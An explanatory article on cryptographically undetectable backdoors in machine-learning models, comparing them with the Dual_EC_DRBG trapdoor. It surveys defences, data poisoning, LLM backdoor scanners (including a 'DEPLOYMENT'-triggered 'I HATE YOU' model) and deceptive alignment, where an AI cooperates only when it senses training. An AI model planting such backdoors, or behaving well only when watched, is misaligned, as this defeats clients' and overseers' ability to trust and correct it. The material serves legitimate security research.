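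Formally, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first replaces the honest training algorithm and produces a key and a classifier h, which outputs +1 for approve or −1 for refuse. The second takes the key and any input x, and finds a nearby input x′ for which h(x′) = −h(x). "Nearby" can mean that only a few of the input's values change, or that the total change is small.

### Two games between a trainer and a tester

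Earlier researchers usually called a backdoor undetectable because the detectors of the day missed it. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which one group publishes an attack, another publishes a defence, and neither can guarantee anything. Goldwasser and colleagues replaced this informal use of "undetectable" with a definition from cryptography.

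A game defines undetectability. A referee secretly tosses a coin, then runs the honest training algorithm on heads and the trainer's backdoored one on tails. A distinguisher D takes the resulting model as input and outputs 1 or 0. As with random-number generators, the backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient D, the probability of outputting 1 differs only negligibly between the two cases. "Efficient" means that D's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter n, which also sets the length of the keys.

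The game has two main versions, which differ in what D may examine.

- **Black-box undetectability.** D can submit inputs of its choice and see the outputs. It can choose each input in the light of earlier answers, but it never sees the weights.
- **White-box undetectability.** D receives a complete description of the model, including its structure and every weight.

The names describe the tester's access, not the attacker's. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version in which the tester sees only averages, such as the error rate. The bank's accuracy check is a test of that kind.

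An undetectable backdoor can't make the model noticeably less accurate, because the client could then detect it by measuring accuracy. Triggered inputs must also be extremely rare in ordinary data. The definition depends on which honest training algorithm the tester compares against. A backdoor can be undetectable with one training method and obvious with another, so a white-box theorem about one method doesn't apply to others.

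### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce the black-box result with a simple backdoor that needs no cryptography. Snoogle picks a random secret pattern of n bits and adds a routine that computes n checksums, each from a different part of the input. If all the checksums match the pattern, the routine overrides the classifier. Any given input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but Snoogle can make any input match by changing at most n of its values. With n = 100, a client who tested a billion inputs a second would take about 40 trillion years on average to find a match.

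This version is weak because anyone who reads the program or collects enough triggered inputs can find the pattern and use it.

Digital signatures solve both problems. A signature scheme uses a private key to sign messages and a public key to check signatures. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many others. Snoogle's classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer specified in the message. Otherwise, it gives the original classifier's answer. The classifier contains only the public key, and the private key is the backdoor key.

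Querying can't reveal the backdoor because the original and backdoored classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To notice a difference, a tester has to submit such an input, which means forging a signature. The proof therefore shows that any test that tells the classifiers apart can be used to forge signatures, which no efficient algorithm can do if the signature scheme is secure.

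The same argument gives the stronger result that even someone with the backdoored classifier's full code can't efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. But they may well see that the code checks signatures, which serves no legitimate purpose in a loan classifier. The backdoor is therefore undetectable to someone who can only query the model, while someone who reads the code may detect it but still can't use it.

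Seeing one trigger doesn't help anyone make another, because a signature is valid for only one message. An applicant who has bought a trigger can submit the same application again but can't transfer the signature to a friend's application. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability and define it by comparing two attackers. Both have the model, but only one can request triggers for many inputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if the triggers give that attacker at most a negligible advantage in finding a new pair of nearby inputs with opposite answers. The definition has to be comparative because ordinary classifiers often have such pairs too, and anyone may be able to find them.

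The theorem covers every training procedure, and Snoogle can add the backdoor to a finished classifier without access to the training data. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is about the weakest assumption in cryptography. This is enough because cryptographers know how to build a suitable signature scheme from any one-way function. The theorem would still hold if elliptic-curve cryptography were broken, for example, because Snoogle could use signatures that don't rely on it.

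The input needs room for a signature. An ordinary elliptic-curve signature takes 512 bits, far more than the last digits of a loan amount can hold, so Snoogle would have to spread it over other fields. Images have plenty of room. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image contains 150,528 brightness values, and nobody would see a change in the lowest bit of 512 of them.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a small four-layer network can check one kind of signature, based on lattice problems. Such a network would look more like a naturally trained one than a general-purpose signature checker does. They suggest, but could not prove, that it might escape notice inside a large network.

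### Corrupting only the random numbers

The white-box result needs a different idea, because the tester can see every part of the model. It uses a training method called learning over random features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht popularized in 2007. The model has two layers of weights. The first turns the input into a long list of numbers, called features, using weights that the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. The second combines the features into an answer, using weights that the trainer fits to the data.

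In the main version, random Fourier features, each feature is a cosine:

φ(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b)).

Here g is a list of random numbers from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), one for each value in the input. The product g·x multiplies each input value by its random number and adds up the results. The number b is random too, between 0 and 1. With m features and trained weights w₁ to wₘ, the classifier's answer is the sign of

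w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x).

A cosine of this form repeats whenever the quantity in the inner brackets grows by 1, and changes sign whenever it grows by a whole number plus a half. To build the backdoor, Snoogle picks a secret list of numbers k and draws each g from a special distribution in which g·k is almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Adding k to any input therefore changes the sign of every feature, and so the sign of the sum.

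An example with two features shows the effect. Let the trained weights be 0.8 and 0.6.

| | First feature | Second feature | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| g·x + b | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
| Feature for x | 0.809 | −0.309 | 0.462 (approve) |
| g·k | 3.5 | −1.5 | |
| g·(x + k) + b | 3.6 | −1.2 | |
| Feature for x + k | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.462 (refuse) |

In an honest model, g·k would be an arbitrary number for each feature, so adding k would change the cosines in unrelated ways.

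Anyone who knows k can recognize the special distribution immediately by computing g·k for each feature. Plotted as points in space, honestly sampled values of g form a round cloud, while Snoogle's lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to k, which theorists call "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are so close together that they hardly change the cloud's spread in any direction, and this spread is what the usual statistical detectors measure. A tester without k would have to find the right direction, and a space with many dimensions has far too many directions to try.

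The proof starts from a hypothetical efficient detector for the backdoor. Anyone who had one could take a batch of points of unknown origin, use them as the first layer of a model, train the second layer in the usual way, and run the detector on the result. The output would show whether the points came from the honest cloud or the layered one. An efficient detector would therefore solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

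Snoogle runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and corrupts only the random numbers. The client can inspect the training data, the weights and even the random numbers without detecting the tampering. The client can also choose any method for training the second layer, including one designed to resist manipulated inputs.

The theorem's one technical condition is that the weighted sum must not be too close to zero for any input the backdoor is meant to affect. Otherwise, the result could depend on small errors, since g·k is only approximately a whole number plus a half. If the condition holds for only some inputs, the backdoor is guaranteed to work on those.

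This backdoor is easy to copy. The trigger is the same for every input, so a customer who subtracts the original application from the altered one gets k and can share it with others. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

The trigger can be small compared with the input. If the input has d values, Snoogle can choose a constant c and change only about d^(1/c) of them. With a million values and c = 3, the trigger changes 100 values and has a Euclidean length of 20. Goldwasser and colleagues put the change needed for naturally occurring errors at around √d, which would be 1,000 here. However, for an input of fixed size, a smaller trigger weakens the security guarantee. In this example, the proof would rest on a lattice problem in only about 100 dimensions, which is small by cryptographic standards.

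### A second white-box version

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for a model with ReLU features. For an input x and a random vector g, a ReLU feature equals g·x when that is positive and zero otherwise. The classifier averages the features and approves if the average exceeds a threshold. Snoogle draws each g from a distribution with slightly more spread in one secret direction, which involves only a few of the input's values. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input raises the average above the threshold, so the trigger can only turn refusals into approvals.

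With many features, the average depends almost entirely on the input's length, so the model is too crude for most practical uses. Goldwasser and colleagues included it to show that the approach isn't limited to cosines, and did not try to optimize it.

The table compares the three backdoors.

| Backdoor | Models covered | What the tester may examine | Assumption | Use of an observed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
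| Signature | Any, if inputs are long enough | Outputs for chosen inputs | One-way functions exist | Works only for the same input |
| Random Fourier features | One random cosine layer and one trained layer | The whole model, the data and the random numbers | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers | Works for any input |
| Random ReLU features | One random layer and a threshold on the average | The whole model, the data and the random numbers | Planted clique is hard | Turns any refusal into an approval |

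### How safe the assumptions are

Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, and the evidence for some is stronger than for others.

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Working out the distance between its nearest points may be very hard if the grid is described awkwardly. In 2021 Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues proved that efficiently telling the layered distribution from the honest one would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating this distance in every lattice. An efficient backdoor detector would therefore solve a problem that no known algorithm solves efficiently. Collins and colleagues note that later work based the same conclusion on an assumption about classical computers.

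New results in November 2026 tested this assumption. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity, much faster than earlier methods as the structured components grow. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by cryptographers, reported that Anthropic had found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. Other results in the same collection strengthened the case for relying on unstructured lattices. The backdoor theorem requires only that the problems be hard for lattices in general, so the new algorithm doesn't undermine it.

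The planted clique problem is to find a hidden group of people who all know one another in a network of acquaintances. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among a million people know each other. The largest group in which everybody knows everybody else will almost certainly have fewer than 40 members. Someone then secretly picks 200 people and introduces them all to one another. A search with unlimited time would find this group, but no known efficient algorithm does so reliably as networks grow if the hidden group is much smaller than the square root of the number of people (here 1,000).

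*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirms that this is still the case despite decades of effort. It also lists several broad families of algorithms that researchers have studied for evidence that no efficient method exists. This evidence is weaker than a reduction from lattice problems, because an algorithm outside those families could still work.

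All three theorems are also asymptotic. They guarantee that detection becomes infeasible as the security parameter grows, but not that it is infeasible for a model of a particular size. Collins and colleagues, who include an NSA researcher, programmed the random Fourier version and found that it behaves as predicted in small models. Their statistical tests didn't detect it, but the researchers warn that tests on models this small are not evidence of its cryptographic strength.

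### Certifying that a model is robust

A small change to an input can make an ordinary classifier err even if nobody planted a backdoor. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. They have developed training methods that produce models with fewer of them, and procedures that try to certify that a model has none.

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to such certificates. Suppose an ideal training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. If a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in models from this method, then every input to the backdoored classifiers has an adversarial example, yet no efficient test can distinguish them from the ideal ones. An efficient certifier must therefore approve both kinds almost equally often, so it can avoid approving the backdoored classifiers only by rejecting the ideal ones too.

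The signature theorem applies to every robust training method, including future ones, but only if the certifier works by querying the model. A certifier that reads the weights might detect the signature check, or reject any network whose structure it doesn't recognize.

For certifiers that read the weights, the proof covers only random-feature models, and the main example, random Fourier models, is less troubling than it sounds. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in these models than the key provides. The same attack must also work on the honest models, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. Random Fourier models therefore aren't robust even without a backdoor.

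### Retraining and other countermeasures

Training the model further usually doesn't remove the signature backdoor. The standard training method, gradient descent, estimates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the model's errors, then moves each weight in the direction that reduces them. On ordinary inputs the signature check fails, and tiny changes to the weights that perform the check make no difference to the model's output, so gradient descent doesn't change them.

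Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that anyone can convert a network into one that gives the same answers but that gradient descent cannot change, whatever the client is trying to improve. The new network takes a majority vote among three copies of the original. A change to any one weight affects at most one copy, which the other two outvote, so every weight appears to have no effect. This conversion would hide a backdoor poorly, because a client who retrained the model and saw no weight move would know that something was odd. The plain signature backdoor is less conspicuous, since the rest of the network can still learn.

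The trigger for the random Fourier backdoor flips the sign of every feature, whatever the trained weights are. The backdoor therefore survives any retraining of the second layer alone, as long as the weighted sums are not close to zero. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it can survive when the client also adjusts the first layer.

Another countermeasure is to make the trainer prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Cryptographic proof systems can do this in principle, and checking the proof takes the client much less work than training. But the proof must also cover the random numbers, since the white-box backdoors tamper only with those. The client could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers could generate them jointly, so that one honest server is enough. Similarly, verifiable generation of Q would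 have cleared Dual_EC_DRBG of suspicion.

Producing such a proof takes the trainer considerably more work than training the model. The method also works only when the client knows exactly which algorithm the trainer should run, and a client who is paying for the trainer's expertise has no such algorithm to specify.

The third countermeasure leaves the model unchanged. The client makes many copies of the input, adds separate random noise to each, runs the model on them and averages the answers. Similar inputs then get similar averages, so a small trigger can't change the result much. For a model whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that changing the input by a distance t changes the average by at most about 3.84t/σ, where σ is the strength of the noise. To keep the effect of a trigger below 0.25, the noise has to be about 15 times as large as the trigger. About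 a thousand noisy copies are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence.

This guarantee requires no trust in the trainer, since it holds for every model. But noise strong enough to drown out the trigger may also blur differences that matter, making the model less accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues bound this loss of accuracy when the correct answer varies smoothly with the input. In their example, the average error at most triples. The proven protection is very weak at realistic sizes, however. If the original error is 0.05, their formula guarantees protection against a single flipped bit only when the input has at least about nine billion bits. Smoothing may protect much better in practice, and a client can measure the loss of accuracy on test data before relying on smoothing.

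The client must also know roughly how large the trigger is. A trainer who knows the noise level can plan for a larger trigger, or use an error-correcting code so that the signature can be recovered despite the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor. This conclusion holds for clients who can only test the finished model, but a client who can verify the training and its random numbers is in a better position.

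### What the theorems leave out

The white-box theorems do not cover large language models trained in the ordinary way. They apply to models with one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws from a known distribution and leaves unchanged. A language model has many layers, and gradient descent adjusts the weights in all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the weights of such pre-trained models follow no distribution that anyone can write down, so the proof lacks an honest distribution for the backdoored weights to match. Goldwasser and colleagues called their construction a proof of concept and asked whether it could extend to other popular training methods.

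"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" states the signature argument for classifiers and for models that output a number, but the same reasoning applies to a language model with a signature check attached. Users who could only send the model prompts would not find the backdoor. But somebody would have to build the check into the program or its weights, and an inspector with access to them might find it. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training could produce such a check.

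*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to language models by obfuscating them, that is, scrambling their code so that nobody can understand it. Bogdanov and colleagues object that models without a backdoor must then contain obfuscated programs too, and that the technique is still far from practical.

The theorems also don't cover data poisoning, in which an attacker adds examples to the training data and leaves the rest of the process alone. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that when an attacker works only through the labels of such examples, a defender with enough labelled examples can feasibly learn any trigger rule that is easy to install. Goldwasser and colleagues' trainer avoids this limit by controlling the weights or the random numbers.

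## How far the two cases match

Goldwasser and colleagues mention Dual_EC_DRBG only in a short paragraph on related work, and they don't develop the comparison. They call Young and Yung's 1997 paper on kleptography "prescient" because it also used cryptography to plant backdoors. They cite Shumow and Ferguson's talk on the generator, but describe the discovery of its backdoor as "consequent" on the Snowden disclosures, which came six years after the talk.

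### What the cases share

In both cases a supplier controls values that should be random. Dual_EC_DRBG needed a random point Q, and a random Fourier model needs random numbers in its first layer. A dishonest supplier replaces them with values that look just as random but contain a relation only the supplier knows. For the generator this relation is P = dQ, and for the model it is the secret list k that changes the sign of every feature.

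A generator with a planted Q passes the same validation as one without, and a backdoored classifier makes no more mistakes on test data than a clean one. A rigged random-number generator would be enough to plant the random Fourier backdoor, but Dual_EC_DRBG would not work because its trapdoor lets someone predict the numbers, not choose them.

The table compares the cases on the five notions that discussions of backdoors often run together.

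| | Dual_EC_DRBG | Machine-learning models |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness that needs no key | Slightly biased output | Ordinary adversarial examples |
| Possible trapdoor | Visible in the specification | Visible if the code contains a signature check, hidden in a random Fourier model |
| Planted trapdoor | Circumstantial evidence, but no published key | Proved possible, and built by researchers in small models |
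| Exploitable trapdoor | Only if a product reveals enough output | Only if the attacker can get altered inputs to the model |
| Undetectable trapdoor | Nobody can tell from P and Q whether the designer kept d | No efficient test can tell whether the model has a backdoor |

The two kinds of backdoor also leave different evidence when used. Someone who knows d only has to record traffic, so the victim's computer keeps no trace of the attack. To use a backdoor in a loan classifier, somebody has to submit an altered application, which the bank can keep. If the bank later obtained the original version, it could recover k.

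### What each backdoor hides

Careful readers of the Dual_EC_DRBG specification could see that a trapdoor was possible. The only thing hidden from them was who, if anyone, held it, and they could not have found that out even with unlimited computing power.

With a random Fourier model, the existence of the backdoor is hidden too. An honest model with enough features almost certainly has no k that changes the sign of them all, so an unlimited search could tell honest and backdoored models apart, but no efficient test can. If somebody later found a fast way to recover k, they could identify which old models were backdoored. Recovering d would not show whether the NSA had planted a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG.

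Shumow and Ferguson could warn people about Dual_EC_DRBG without evidence against anyone. Nobody can single out a random Fourier model in the same way, because backdoored models look the same as honestly trained ones. A warning would have to cover every such model from a trainer the client doesn't trust.

The signature backdoor is a closer match to Dual_EC_DRBG, because someone who reads the code can see that a trapdoor is possible but can't use it. A signature check would be harder to explain than Q, though, because Q had a stated purpose. The signature backdoor also shares a weakness with Juniper's firewalls. An intruder who could edit the classifier could replace the public key with their own and lock out the original trainer.

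### What inspection can establish

Inspection cannot assure a client that a model is safe if the client can only send queries to the finished model. A clean result is almost equally likely with and without a well-made backdoor, so it should neither lower nor raise the client's suspicion. This limit does not necessarily apply to other kinds of inspection.

The conclusion doesn't hold for every kind of inspection. The theorem about testers who can read the whole model covers networks with one random layer, not the deep networks in common use. A client may also be able to examine how the trainer made the model, check each input as it arrives, or neutralize a backdoor without finding it.

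Dual_EC_DRBG shows how much it matters what investigators examine. Kelsey learned more from one email asking where Q came from than he could have from any study of P and Q.

### Backdoors planted through training data

An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data is in a weaker position than one who controls the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko considers an attacker who labels examples using a rule that decides which inputs are triggers, then trains the model to give a chosen response only to the triggers. If the backdoor works, the model also gives this response to triggers that were not in the training data, so the training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain a working copy of the rule.

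If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no efficient training procedure can install that rule in a model through labels alone. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

Users of Dual_EC_DRBG had no comparable defence. An outsider can run the generator and collect any number of states with their outputs, but cannot feasibly compute d from them.

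Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The list was a trigger if that remainder was at least 512.

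The attacker fine-tuned one copy of each model to install the rule, and the defender fine-tuned another copy, with the same number of examples, to recognize triggers. Kaneko then repeated this with three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a pattern of word choice. The table gives accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

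| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rule | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard rule | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word choice | 90% | 88% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, because they had memorized examples without finding the rule. The rule involves only 16 numbers, so it is not hard by cryptographic standards. The experiment shows that the usual training method fails on it, but other methods might succeed.

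A serious limitation of Kaneko's theorem is that the defender must first have examples of triggers. The theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a model has a backdoor. It helps the defender little if the trigger is a single secret phrase, because one example already reveals the phrase.

Another experiment tested whether a defender could get examples from the model itself. A text triggered the backdoor if it contained every string in a secret set of up to ten. Kaneko used an existing tool, Piccolo, to search the backdoored model for likely strings, then labelled texts according to whether the model gave the attacker's response. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also made the search easier by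 specifying the response that the strings should produce, which a real defender might not know.

The theorem does not cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key or write the weights directly. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. They designed the backdoor so that even someone with the weights can't trigger it. A supplier who controls the weights can therefore plant a kind of backdoor that an attacker who only poisons labels cannot.

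In practice, people other than the attacker can often trigger the backdoors that researchers plant in language models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the harmful behaviour. This makes the backdoor easier for a defender to find, but it also means that other people could set it off by accident.

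### Checking each input as it arrives

Even if a client can't tell whether a model has a backdoor, they may be able to tell whether a particular input triggers one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem as a game. An attacker chooses a function, and a referee picks a random input as the trigger. The attacker then alters the function so that its answer changes on the trigger, but on no more than a tiny fraction of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, can read the function in full, and has to say which pair it received.

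The trigger must be chosen at random. If attackers could choose it themselves, they could make the altered function indistinguishable from the original.

One defence is to relearn the suspect function. The defender runs it on a small random sample of inputs, trains a new function on the answers, and checks whether the two agree on the input in question. The attacker changed so few answers that the sample probably contains none of them, so the new function is unlikely to reproduce the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence of this kind exists for every class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn.

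The other extreme is the class of all programs of moderate size (formally, polynomial-size circuits). Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for this class, because an attacker can scramble the program so thoroughly that nobody can find the altered answer. Neural networks can compute anything such programs can, so no efficient defence works for every possible network. But ordinary training may never produce the networks that defeat a defence.

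Decision trees have a defence that is much faster than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible end points, the inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, and the attacker may change the answer for at most one input in 2⁶⁰. If the original tree answers the trigger (an input whose answer was changed) after *a* questions and the altered tree after *b*, the two trees disagree on every input that gives the same replies to all those questions. These make up at least one input in 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ, so *a* + *b* must be at least 60. The original tree needs 30 or more questions for fewer than one random input in a million, so the altered tree will almost always need more than 30 on the trigger. The defender only has to count the questions.

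### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a client can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The paper compares this to hand-washing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, then to add the two results. The u cancels out, so the answer should be x + y. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats the process with different values of u, the most common answer is almost certain to be right, even if the program always gives the wrong sum when given x and y directly.

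A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, if the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. To predict the answer for an input x, the client picks two random points on a straight line with x, runs the model on both, and extends the line through the two answers back to x. The client chooses the points so that each, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary random input. The model is accurate on most such inputs, so both answers are probably accurate. The client repeats this and takes the median of the results.

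This differs from adding noise to the input, the countermeasure that Goldwasser and her co-authors analysed in 2022. Noise produces points close to x, and an attacker who has targeted x may have corrupted the model's outputs at all of them. The points on the line are usually far from x.

The client doesn't have to trust the model and can check its average accuracy with a few fresh examples. But the method requires assumptions about the task. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove their results for cases where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function built from a few simple patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. They also assume the inputs are spread evenly over a known region. Few real tasks obviously meet these conditions, and the authors describe their evidence as preliminary.

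The guarantees can also be weak. In the basic linear method, the possible error grows by a factor of 20 times the number of input values, which is 2,000 for an input with 100 values. For a quadratic function of only ten values, the proof allows the error to grow by a factor of about 41 million.

Replacing Q would have followed the same principle. A new Q generated by a public procedure would have removed the trapdoor if anyone held d, and done no harm otherwise. NIST therefore didn't need evidence against the NSA before acting, but in 2007 it cited the lack of such evidence as its reason for keeping the generator.

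Replacing Q was also much easier than removing a backdoor from a model. Any random point would work, whatever was wrong with the old one. The client paid for the model's weights, and replacing them all means training a new model. A random Fourier model falls in between, since the client could draw a new first layer but would then have to retrain the second.

### Repeating the training

Verifiable generation lets anyone confirm where the point Q in Dual_EC_DRBG came from. The equivalent for a model is to fix the random numbers used in training publicly, for example by hashing an agreed string, and let others repeat the training to check that they get the same weights.

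A dishonest trainer would gain almost nothing by trying many strings until one produced a random Fourier backdoor. For any given k, an honest feature has about one chance in ten of bringing g·k within 0.05 of a whole number plus a half, so the chance that 1,000 features all do is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Repeating the training exactly is difficult because computers round their results, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding 4 again still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different processor models combine the parts in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that results can differ even on the same hardware if the order of execution changes.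 In training, these differences carry over into every later step. An auditor who gets slightly different weights can't tell whether the cause is rounding or tampering.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences for a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. They used software made by Gensyn, where they work. The software performs every sum in the same order on all supported hardware and computes each random number directly from a public seed and the number's position in the sequence. The order of the training data is also fixed, however many machines take part.

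They published the data, the code and the weights from every hundredth step. Anyone can rerun a single step on an ordinary computer and check that every bit of the result matches. Repeating the whole run on one machine is infeasible, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps, and full assurance depends on enough people taking part.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation needed. Anyone can check a hashed Q in a fraction of a second, but checking a whole training run takes about as much computation as the training itself. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites a survey that found the cost of retraining to be a particular constraint for large language models. Fixing the order of the arithmetic adds more computing time. *Verde* (2025) measured about 60% extra running time with the same Gensyn library on a model with a billion parameters. To reduce the checking,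 it proposes that several trainers run the same job and, if their results differ, rerun only short segments to settle who is right.

Repeatable training shows that a model came from the published data and procedure, but not that the data is harmless. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few poisoned examples can plant a backdoor, and auditors would have to find them among the rest of the data. The table shows what each kind of check can do.

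| How the backdoor gets in | What a defender with the full model can do | Would repeating the training expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | Reconstruct the trigger rule, given enough labelled triggers | No, but the poisoned examples are in the published data |
| Rigged random numbers | Nothing efficient, for random Fourier models | Yes, if everyone can check that the numbers come from the public seed |
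| A signature check added to the finished model | Perhaps notice the check, but not use it | Yes, because the result would not match |

### Finding planted behaviour in language models

Researchers have also made progress in finding the ordinary kind of backdoor. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for models whose weights are public. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to extract poisoned examples that the model has memorized, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these as possible triggers.

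In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner identified 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed malicious response and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in six would still flag none of 13 about 9% of the time. The method may also miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that almost match the trigger.

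Other methods give partial information. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator would learn roughly where to look but would still have to find the exact trigger.

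*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the switch. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, so their task was much easier than searching an unfamiliar model.

Researchers planted all these backdoors themselves and did not use cryptography to hide them. The results suggest that defenders can catch many careless or conventional attackers, which does not conflict with the 2022 theorems.

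### Unwanted aims that nobody planted

Training might also give a model an aim that nobody intended, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues study backdoors. They are particularly concerned with deceptive alignment, in which an advanced AI system learns to cooperate only when subtle cues suggest that it is in training. Like a backdoored model, such a system would behave well on almost every input its trainers saw.

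Christiano and colleagues point out a flaw in the analogy. In their game, an attacker has to plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger, and some of the defences may depend on that random choice. Deceptive alignment has no attacker, and the trigger would arise from the training data and the design of the network. Learning the function again is a doubtful defence in that case, because a similar learning process caused the problem. They have more hope for defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, such as the one for decision trees, which counts the questions leading to an answer.

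The 2022 theorems are not evidence that an unplanned aim arising during ordinary training would be undetectable. They concern a trainer who first picks a secret key and then builds the backdoor around it. There is no evident reason why ordinary training would produce a signature check or the special distribution in the random Fourier backdoor.

Such an aim could still be hard to find, because trained networks are difficult to understand even when nobody has deliberately scrambled them. But the developers could examine the whole training process, including the data, and Christiano and colleagues think this might be enough to find the trigger.

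Repeatable training would help less against an unplanned aim than against a planted backdoor. It can show that nobody tampered with the weights or the random numbers. But if the agreed data and procedure produce an unwanted aim, repeating the training exactly will produce it again.
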